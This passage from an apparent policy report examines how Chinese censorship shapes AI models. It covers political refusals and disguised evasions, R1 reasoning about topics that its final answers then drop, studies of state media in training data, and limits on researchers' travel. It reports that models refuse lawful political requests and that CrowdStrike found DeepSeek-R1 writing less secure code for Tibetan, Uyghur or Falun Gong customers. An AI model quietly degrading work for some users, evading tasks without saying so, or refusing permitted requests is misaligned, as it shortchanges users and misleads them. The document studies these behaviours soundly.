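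The Chinese models still refused 41.7% of requests for plain criticism, far more than a censor concerned only with organising would need. The models can evidently distinguish criticism from mobilisation better than their refusals suggest. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify some requests, all of them about mobilising people in China. Developers' caution about regulators could explain why the models also refuse criticism, but so could safety training on related subjects.

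When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This overstates how much more helpful the models became, because 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. For example, they recommended official channels or heavily qualified their help. A test that counts only open refusals will therefore make Chinese models look less restricted in Chinese than they are.

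Comparisons between countries were much less conclusive. Liu and colleagues paired 58 harmful political requests, such as rigging elections and suppressing opponents, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The difference between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But 17 of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. When the researchers dropped GPT-4o and Gemini from the American group, the difference disappeared. Any finding that Chinese models refuse more political requests overall therefore depends heavily on which models researchers compare and whether they use requests that any developer might want to block.

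### Wrong and evasive answers

A model that answers a question may still answer it inaccurately. Pan and Xu also counted replies that were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the essential facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, while the American models they scored ranged from 6% to 10%. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within that range. The automatic scoring matched human judgement only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is large.

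Some of these answers challenged the question. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer that described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the online world clean. A few were invented, including one that called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such errors are not necessarily deliberate censorship, because a model trained on little text about Liu might invent a biography without any instruction to hide the real one.

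R1's written reasoning can show what its final answer leaves out. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one through DeepSeek's own interface in February and March 2025. The service returned an error or a blank for 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of the topic's key words. These cases mostly involved criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action. R1 answered normally on all 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

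The 1.9% is far below the 36% that Pan and Xu measured for DeepSeek in the same year, and much of the gap is probably because the two studies defined refusal differently. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as outright refusals, whereas Pan and Xu also counted short apologies. The questions differed too, since many of the 646 topics were ordinary social issues on which censors had removed a particular article.

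Qiu and colleagues then fed R1's reasoning to V3 and compared R1's real answers with V3's, which they treated as the expected ones. On specific events, R1's answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "fact". On broader themes, they used words like "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which are common in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. This is weaker evidence than the 72 missing topics, because V3 has its own writing style and political training, and "innovation" is an everyday word in Chinese business. R1's written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how it reached an answer.

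Findings about how one version of DeepSeek handles politics may not hold for the next, since its answers changed within months. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), the original R1 tended to withhold facts or avoid sensitive terms, while the version released in May 2025 recited party positions, such as the statement that Tibet is an inalienable part of China. Dai and colleagues also recorded different responses about Taiwan in February and April 2025.

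### Code written for disfavoured groups

CrowdStrike's test of R1 suggests that political training might lower the quality of a model's unrelated work without users noticing. That would be more harmful than a refusal, which is easy to notice and which users can get around by switching to another model.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. It then varied the description of the customer, which had no bearing on the task. Some prompts told R1 that the code was for a financial institution or a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, for example, while others specified no customer. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and sent every combination of task and description five times, for 30,250 requests per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. On a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human expert 91% of the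 time about whether the code was vulnerable.

Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of R1's programs when the prompt didn't describe what the code was for, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or about 8 percentage points. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 built a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open, and in 35% of attempts it stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

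CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. Its tentative explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area changes its behaviour elsewhere. As R1 learned to treat Falun Gong or the Uyghurs as bad, it may have come to associate those names with bad output in general.

State media and other text in the pretraining data could also have created this association without any political post-training. Irrelevant details can also distract a model, and some non-political descriptions changed the quality of R1's code, though usually by less. CrowdStrike also tested prompts that named the Islamic State as the customer, but it published no figure for them. If that code was just as poor, the cause would be a general tendency to write worse code for disreputable clients, which would have little to do with the party.

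Chance may account for part of the most striking figure, the 27.2% rate of flawed programs. Each description had 250 responses, so that rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 descriptions, a few would differ from the baseline by that much through luck alone. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because several politically sensitive names had rates above the baseline. CrowdStrike sells protection against this kind of vulnerability and advertises it beneath the findings, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it published its method and its list of descriptions.

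CrowdStrike's test is reasonable evidence that R1 wrote worse code for a few groups that Beijing dislikes, but not that it was bad at coding in general. CrowdStrike called it a very capable coding model, and its baseline rate of vulnerable code, 19%, was typical for a reasoning model of its age. Few customers mention Tibet or Falun Gong when they ask for software, so the problem probably affects few of them directly, but foreign buyers who read about it may come to distrust Chinese models for any purpose.

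### Ordinary business documents

Spörer's test is closer to everyday commercial work. Spörer asked each of twenty models 2,967 questions about revenue, cash flow and similar matters in the annual reports of 495 companies around the world. The eight Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and the other twelve never refused.

Political terms in the documents caused most of the refusals. Three DeepSeek models refused to answer the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5, a Z.ai model, refused questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Six of the 20 questions that Moonshot's interface rejected were about Nintendo, although Spörer found nothing political in Nintendo's report.

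The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.08%. Spörer reached four of the eight models through resellers, which may have bypassed the developers' filters. The total also excludes 20 requests that Kimi rejected, because the reseller's version answered them. Counting them would raise Kimi's rate to about 0.7%. At that rate, a bank that processes thousands of documents automatically would have the nuisance of a few failing for no obvious reason, but more than 99% of the work would be unaffected.

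Kimi K2.6's answers ranked third of the twenty in accuracy, at 83.5%, behind two Claude models and slightly ahead of the human annotators. It invented unsupported facts in 0.13% of answers, compared with 2.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Mathematics, writing and factual knowledge

If political training weakened a model generally, the damage should be smallest in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely by rewarding correct answers to problems. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution and ran test cases on the code, so political judgement played no part in these rewards. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so DeepSeek used a reward model that estimates which reply people would prefer, and a cautious company's preferences can influence those estimates.

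DeepSeek's own results from early 2025 allow a rough comparison. They are old, but they cover all of these abilities in one model whose political refusals were well documented at the time.

| Test | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, % correct) | 79.8 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 9.3 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 2,029 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 759 |
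| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, % of comparisons won) | 87.6 | 70.0 | – | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts in English, % correct) | 30.1 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts in Chinese, % correct) | 63.7 | 68.0 | – | 58.7 |

R1 matched o1, then one of the best American models, in mathematics and programming. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers to open-ended requests and vote for the better one, it shared first place in January 2025 on a ranking that adjusts for style. This is evidence against a general loss of writing ability. But few of the prompts in such tests are likely to involve Chinese politics, so the scores are weak evidence about satire, modern history or political fiction, where refusals would do the most damage.

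Factual recall was R1's weak point. It trailed both OpenAI models on obscure facts in English, though it narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 28.4%. Politics is an unlikely cause, because most such facts have nothing to do with China. Differences in model size and training text are more plausible causes.

The Chinese results are more suggestive. R1 and V3 were built from the same base model, and R1 did better on nearly everything but worse on short factual questions in Chinese. In the first version of its paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek attributed this to safety training, which had made R1 refuse some of the questions. The company wrote that R1 could score over 70% without that training. Learned refusals to questions it could have answered therefore lowered R1's score by at least six percentage points. Safety training covers violence, fraud and many other subjects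 besides politics, and DeepSeek did not publish a breakdown by subject, so the political share of that loss could be large or small.

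## Training data from a censored internet

Political refusals limit what a finished model will answer, and censorship may also limit what a model can learn. Developers gather much of their training text from the internet. In China, the authorities have removed some of that text and written some of it themselves. If what remains is too scarce or distorted, Chinese developers will have worse training data than their American competitors.

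### What is missing from the Chinese web

*Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an essay on the conservative American website HotAir, describes data as a "technological ceiling" that authoritarian control imposes on Chinese AI. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) add that most scientific publications and internet text are in English, while censorship and secretive bureaucracies reduce the quality of China's own data. But the missing text has several causes, only some of them political.

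| Loss | Evidence of its size | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted social media posts | About 13% of posts sampled in 2011 | Censorship |
| Court rulings no longer published | 23 million posted in 2020, 3 million in 2023 | Government restriction |
| Vanished websites | 5.3 million sites in 2017, 3.9 million in 2023 | Commerce and politics |
| Text locked inside apps | No figure | Commercial rivalry |
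| Less Chinese than English text | 5.2% of Common Crawl, against 43.2% for English | Mostly language |

The first figure comes from King and colleagues' study of deleted posts, and the others come from the HotAir essay. Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages that many developers use as a starting point for training data.

Deletions cluster around protests and other sensitive events, so they leave gaps in what a model can learn about those events. If censors deleted 13% of posts at random, the loss would hardly matter, because a model could learn the same vocabulary, grammar and everyday facts from the other 87%. The 13% figure also understates the loss, because it covers only published posts.

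The causes are harder to separate for old websites. In May 2024, a Chinese writer surnamed He published a post about how much of the early Chinese internet had disappeared. According to China Media Project, the writer found the same gaps on Google and Bing as on Chinese search engines. The writer blamed changing technology, companies that closed unprofitable blog platforms and had no reason to keep archives, and the lack of a Chinese equivalent of the Internet Archive. Commentators abroad thought the party's control of history mattered more. The post then disappeared. Both explanations could be right, since an old blog platform earns little and, under delegated enforcement, every forgotten post is a legal risk to the platform's owner.

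A columnist tried something similar in The Star's *As China’s Internet disappears, ‘we lose parts of our collective memory’* (2024), searching Baidu for older pages. The columnist found nothing about Xi Jinping or Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, and three entries for Tencent's founder Pony Ma. The 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed more than 69,000 people and prompted a burst of unusually free reporting, but Baidu returned only nine pages of results from the following year. Baidu may be hiding some pages that still exist, so these searches are better evidence of what a Chinese reader can find than of what a developer could collect.

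Commercial rivalry also limits the text that Chinese developers can train on. Tencent and ByteDance control huge parts of the Chinese-language internet and are reluctant to let other companies use them for training. This hurts start-ups like DeepSeek but probably helps Tencent's and ByteDance's own models. American developers have a similar problem with publishers such as the *New York Times*, which has sued to keep its articles out of training data.

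Language would put Chinese developers at a disadvantage even without censorship, because people in many countries publish in English. The HotAir essay also reports that the share of the world's websites using Chinese fell from 4.3% in 2013 to 1.3%, but a share can fall because other countries' websites multiply faster. The number of Chinese sites did fall between 2017 and 2023, but by a much smaller proportion, about a quarter.

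The Carnegie Endowment points out that censors need examples of dissent to train software that detects it, and repression makes those examples rarer. Governments could use posts from X or Facebook instead, but political discussion there often differs in style from discussion inside China.

### Text that the state wrote

The best evidence on how state media affects language models comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contained 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the second contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

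They compared these with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. For each pair, they measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

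Documents matching state text were about 41 times as numerous as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is slightly unfair because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. Counting documents anywhere on the web that overlap with Wikipedia lowers the ratio to 12 to 1. Only 12% of the documents matching state text came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the state's text from other pages.

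CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose what they train on. To find out whether their models were trained on state-coordinated media, the researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore probably trained on this material. The researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to memorise, so the percentages don't measure how much state media the training data contained.

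A model may memorise a phrase without its opinions changing. To test whether opinions change too, the team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. One copy received scripted news, a second received unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

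After training on 64,000 documents, the copies answered differently when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages said it was. The copy trained on unscripted news said it was not and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy. Scripted news therefore had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general or other state-controlled reporting.

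The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Llama was trained on the new articles at the end of its pretraining, and recent material tends to influence a model more than earlier material. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with much more other material. The 80% figure measures how often answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were.

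The effect on Llama was strongest in Chinese, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With language models as judges, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet's answers to 88.2% for Claude Opus's, although Claude Opus judged both sets, including its own. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the party produced similar results.

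A model's answers could differ between Chinese and English for reasons other than censorship. People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write about it in English, even without direction from the propaganda department. Companies may also do less post-training in Chinese.

The last study therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and unfree countries differ from free ones in other ways. But an explanation specific to China, such as national pride or a quirk of translation, can't account for the pattern across countries.

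The models in these studies are old, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. Messing (2026), a team member, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Newer models also completed far more of the state's phrases, as expected of larger models. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), the team said it had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence models this way, though it expects them to try.

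### American models read the same web

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models show this bias too, so it isn't a handicap for Chinese developers alone. Censorship inside China has affected the products of companies that the CAC does not regulate, probably without anyone intending it.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese information controls, including government and state media sites, and found material from 325 of them. They then tested seven American models by asking identically worded questions in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in Traditional characters, it described mass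 detention, forced indoctrination and genocide.

The overall results were less clear than that example. The researchers asked about 1,147 sensitive subjects and 491 ordinary nouns, ten times each, and compared the answers in four ways. Every model showed a significant difference on at least some measures. But the researchers counted a difference in refusals in either direction as evidence of censorship bias, and most models refused more often in Traditional characters. Of the 42 comparisons that didn't involve refusals, 20 showed the expected bias.

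One of those measures was a classifier trained to tell articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers wrote their questions in Chinese, it rated GPT-4o, Llama and both Gemini models as closer to censored text in Simplified characters than in Traditional, but both Claude models as closer in Traditional. Some measures also differed for the ordinary nouns, which suggests that cultural differences or the amount of text in each script contributed to the results. The study supports the idea that censored text affects American models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the measure.

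American models also refuse some political requests that would be lawful where the user lives. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them in English, from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforced laws against criticising the authorities. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US.

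| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 14% | 34% |

Two of the ten models are Chinese, but excluding them barely changes the averages, to about 16% and 34%. DeepSeek's models were no more selective than several American ones in this test. Two American models refused nothing, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

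The Board left the cause open, but Chinese propaganda is unlikely to be the main one. The pattern included Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and the questions were in English, where Waight and colleagues found the influence of Chinese state media to be weaker. Developers may have trained their models to avoid putting users in danger. Many refusals mentioned safety or local law, though a model's stated reasons are unreliable. Taiwan does not fit the legal explanation well, because it protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four free countries. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that neither the Board's report nor the *Nature* paper shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing.

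### Other sources of data

Chinese developers do not have to rely on the Chinese web. Common Crawl is free to download, so a lab in Hangzhou can train on the same English pages as one in San Francisco. The Chinese standard's limits on training data may rule out some foreign news sites, but they leave most English text about science, business and everyday life available. Kimi's high score on questions about company reports from around the world would be unlikely if there were a general shortage of good text.

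Computer code and mathematics are even less exposed to censorship, and developers can use models to produce more of both. In the automatically checked part of its training, R1 learned from its own attempts at problems, so a developer can extend the method to millions of problems without collecting more Chinese web pages. This is probably the strongest reply to the shortage argument, because programming and reasoning are central to the competition between leading models.

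Machine-generated text is less useful for recovering facts than for producing new proofs, because a model can't reconstruct an eyewitness account that censors deleted before anyone copied it. C4ISRNET's *Inside China, artificial intelligence is a snake eating its own tail* (2026), an opinion piece on an American defence news site, predicts "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information. In its account, the refusals and official phrases that chatbots produce today become training data for later models. That could happen with Chinese politics if developers train on chatbot text without checking it, but it is much less likely in subjects where a program can discard wrong answers.

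A shortage of data is not obvious even for facts in Chinese. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 both beat GPT-4o on the Chinese factual test described earlier, and R1 lost points for refusing to answer as well as for gaps in its knowledge. On political questions, Waight and colleagues found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese, and Messing found the same tendency in both languages in the newer V4 Pro. Plenty of English text criticises the Chinese government, so post-training or deliberate selection of data is a more likely explanation than a lack of other views in the training data.

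The state can also supply data that private companies elsewhere would struggle to obtain. The Cybersecurity Law now commits it to supporting training data, and health care shows how useful that support could be. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, describes one firm that said it had free access to complete records for roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test. Graylin knows of no comparable arrangement in the United States or the European Union. The figure comes from a single firm, but such records could be a large advantage in medical AI.

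The HotAir essay, by contrast, describes public health data as increasingly restricted. The two accounts are compatible if the government gives selected companies data that it withholds from everyone else. This would help those companies but make it harder for independent researchers to check their models. It also would not replace the public record in other fields. For example, a model that advises on Chinese labour disputes will have been trained on far fewer recent court rulings than it could have been if the courts had kept publishing them at the 2020 rate.

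## Limits on researchers' travel, foreign contacts and access to outside information

Chinese developers can make up for much of what censors delete at home by training on foreign text. Their researchers also depend on foreign people and ideas. They read foreign papers and meet colleagues at conferences, and some have studied or worked abroad. The Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites in mainland China, has restricted their reading for years. Since 2025 the government has also tightened its control over where leading AI researchers can travel.

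### Permission to leave the country

In March 2025, the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributes the advice to fears of data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching. Some engineers at private companies already had to report foreign trips, but did not necessarily need approval.

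By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had told selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state-owned companies, but extending this to private firms was unusual. Officials chose people by how much their work mattered to the country as well as by rank or employer, so an engineer with rare knowledge could be on the list while a more senior manager was not.

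In September, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). The likely reason for the extension is that people are less likely to stay abroad if their families are still in China.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources for both reports, and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions. Nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it. The text of only one of the recent measures is public.

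| Date | Measure | Who it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports |
| By May 2026 | Approval before foreign travel | Selected staff at private AI firms | Anonymous sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaches of technology export rules | Any Chinese citizen who commits one | Published regulation |
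| September 2026 | Approval for relatives' travel | Families of some AI and chip executives | Anonymous sources |

### The published exit rules

Article 4 of the published regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger "industrial security" or "technological security". The regulation sets no time limit for these bans. Under a separate clause, people who commit offences abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving for between six months and three years.

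Under Article 6, the authorities must give the person a written explanation of the facts, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the decision. They can withhold the explanation if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, argue that the regulation allows exit bans only for actual violations, so officials cannot stop people from leaving just because of their job or employer. They also say it creates no new general system of exit approval. If they are right, the regulation cannot be the legal basis for the approvals that Bloomberg described, which depend on a person's importance rather than on any offence. The approval system seems to rely on unpublished instructions, perhaps with help from employers. State-owned companies, for example, are known to keep their senior executives' passports. If the instructions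 are unpublished, researchers will find it hard to tell whether they are covered or to appeal.

Other lawyers doubt that the published text offers much protection either. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without the promised explanation. The CAC responded to such worries by saying that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, and that ordinary travellers with legitimate reasons have nothing to fear. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said that outsiders will learn how officials use the power only once there are cases. The government had issued no detailed guidance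 when the regulation took effect, according to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026).

### Fewer leaks, and what they may cost

The government has an understandable reason for these controls. Researchers at a leading laboratory learn much that never appears in its papers, such as which experiments failed or how to stop a long training run from going wrong, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* notes that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to attract AI experts from other companies. Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots, increased officials' fear of losing people and technology, and Beijing later made Meta undo the deal. Travel approval lets the state stop some departures and warn other travellers about what they may discuss.

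The controls could also drive talent away. Engineers who want an international career may leave before they become important enough for the list. Companies may find it harder to recruit and keep staff, and Chinese researchers working abroad may decide not to return. These losses would appear slowly because people on the list cannot easily leave, so a laboratory might do well for several years even as fewer young researchers joined it from abroad. The approval system is too new for migration data to show whether this is happening.

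Missing conferences does less harm, though the harm is more immediate. A researcher can publish a paper without travelling, but will miss conversations about unfinished work and failed experiments. Researchers would presumably need the same approval to meet foreign colleagues about the dangers of AI. Even if officials usually agree, having to ask may discourage people from accepting an invitation.

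### Research behind the Great Firewall

The Great Firewall blocks many services entirely, not just their political content. Mainland users cannot reach Google, YouTube or Facebook, among other sites, according to RADII's *Sidestepping the Great Firewall*. The block on YouTube stops people from watching machine learning lectures as well as protest footage.

In the 2010s, Chinese academics complained publicly that the firewall blocked Google Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and papers by foreign colleagues. China Digital Times collected some of their comments. One academic told the newspaper *China Science Daily* that it was very difficult to lead the world in research without knowing what other countries had achieved.

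The usual workaround is a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad. The firewall can detect the connection to that server but not which site the user is visiting. The authorities restrict and sometimes disrupt unlicensed VPNs, which can make them slow and unreliable. Some companies and universities have approved international connections. Researchers can also use copies of papers and software on Chinese sites, or ask a colleague abroad to send a file. A well-funded AI laboratory probably loses little more than time, but a student at a small provincial university has fewer of these options and may not find out about some foreign work.

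### What the block on Google did to inventions

*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) provides the best measurement of the firewall's effect on technical work. It examines what happened after China suddenly blocked Google's search engine and related services on 1 June 2014. Scientific databases stayed available, so the block mainly made it harder for inventors to find knowledge.

Zheng and Wang compared patents filed in the United States by inventors living in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where Google still worked. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed after the block. Suppose the average Chinese invention was worth $700,000 both before and after the block, while the average value of similar inventions elsewhere rose from $700,000 to $757,000. Zheng and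 Wang would attribute the $57,000 gap to the block, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

After the block, inventors in China drew less on knowledge far from their own specialities. The economic value of their inventions fell by about 8%, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. Inventors with many collaborators were less affected, perhaps because they could ask people instead of searching. Search narrowed more in technologies close to basic science.

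The comparison rules out causes that affected the whole region, such as a global change in demand for electronics, but it cannot fully rule out something else that changed only in China around 2014. The 8% is a difference in level, so it does not mean Chinese inventors fall another 8% behind every year.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The field is close to science, which suggests a larger effect, but leading AI researchers work in big teams, which should make it smaller. They can also ask a Chinese chatbot to find related work, and many AI papers appear on free sites that specialists check every day. Patent value is also a poor measure of progress in language models, which depends heavily on computing power and engineering skill. The study is good evidence that a block imposed for political reasons can damage technical work unrelated to politics, but its 8% figure should not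 be used as an estimate of how much the firewall affects DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### A workforce trained mostly at home

Travel limits would hurt Chinese AI most if its best people had to train abroad, but the careers of DeepSeek's staff suggest that many do not. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five major papers, using OpenAlex, a public database that records the institutions researchers name on their publications. In an update published by the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, they added papers from December 2025 and April 2026.

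| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors had no recorded affiliation outside China. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 with American experience had spent just one year in the United States, and only 3 of the 9 who had been there for at least five years still had an American affiliation. In the 2026 update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

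In the same data, the 80 authors with American ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of the core team of 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only 10 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a much smaller share than among all authors. If travel controls discourage researchers from returning to China, DeepSeek could lose a disproportionately strong group of recruits.

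OpenAlex is an imperfect source for researchers' career histories. Many Chinese researchers share a name, so the database can merge their records. The 2025 study lists Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although the usual accounts describe a career spent in China. It also lists some authors' current affiliations as a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company, which are unlikely employers for people who built a language model. Such mistakes would exaggerate foreign ties. However, the database would understate them by missing anyone who took a degree abroad without publishing anything. The general finding of a large workforce trained in China is probably sound, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

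DeepSeek is also only one company, and a researcher who has never left China may still rely on foreign work. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all language models, in a 2017 paper. China can probably develop AI with fewer researchers trained in California, but it would have more trouble without access to foreign papers. The travel rules do not affect that access.

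### Why Chinese laboratories publish so much

Although the state has made it harder for researchers to travel, their companies have continued to publish papers and model weights. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, cites a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Open Chinese models' share of that usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times and built over 200,000 other models from them.

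Companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Free models bring Alibaba customers for its paid cloud services and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* adds that the attention DeepSeek received showed start-ups how open release could help them attract investment and talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that contributing to open source earns the company respect.

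Releasing models openly also makes up for some of the isolation. A researcher who cannot attend a conference can still download a competitor's model, run it and read how its makers built it. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compared the country's developers to a study group in which everyone builds on everyone else's public releases. Kotasthane and colleagues think this saves Chinese laboratories from repeating one another's work, which American companies have to do because they are secretive. But published weights do not include the training data or a full record of failed experiments, so researchers still miss some of what they would learn from talking to each other.

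### What the new export controls cover

In the summer of 2026, Beijing looked as if it might end this openness. Officials met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials also considered making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law.

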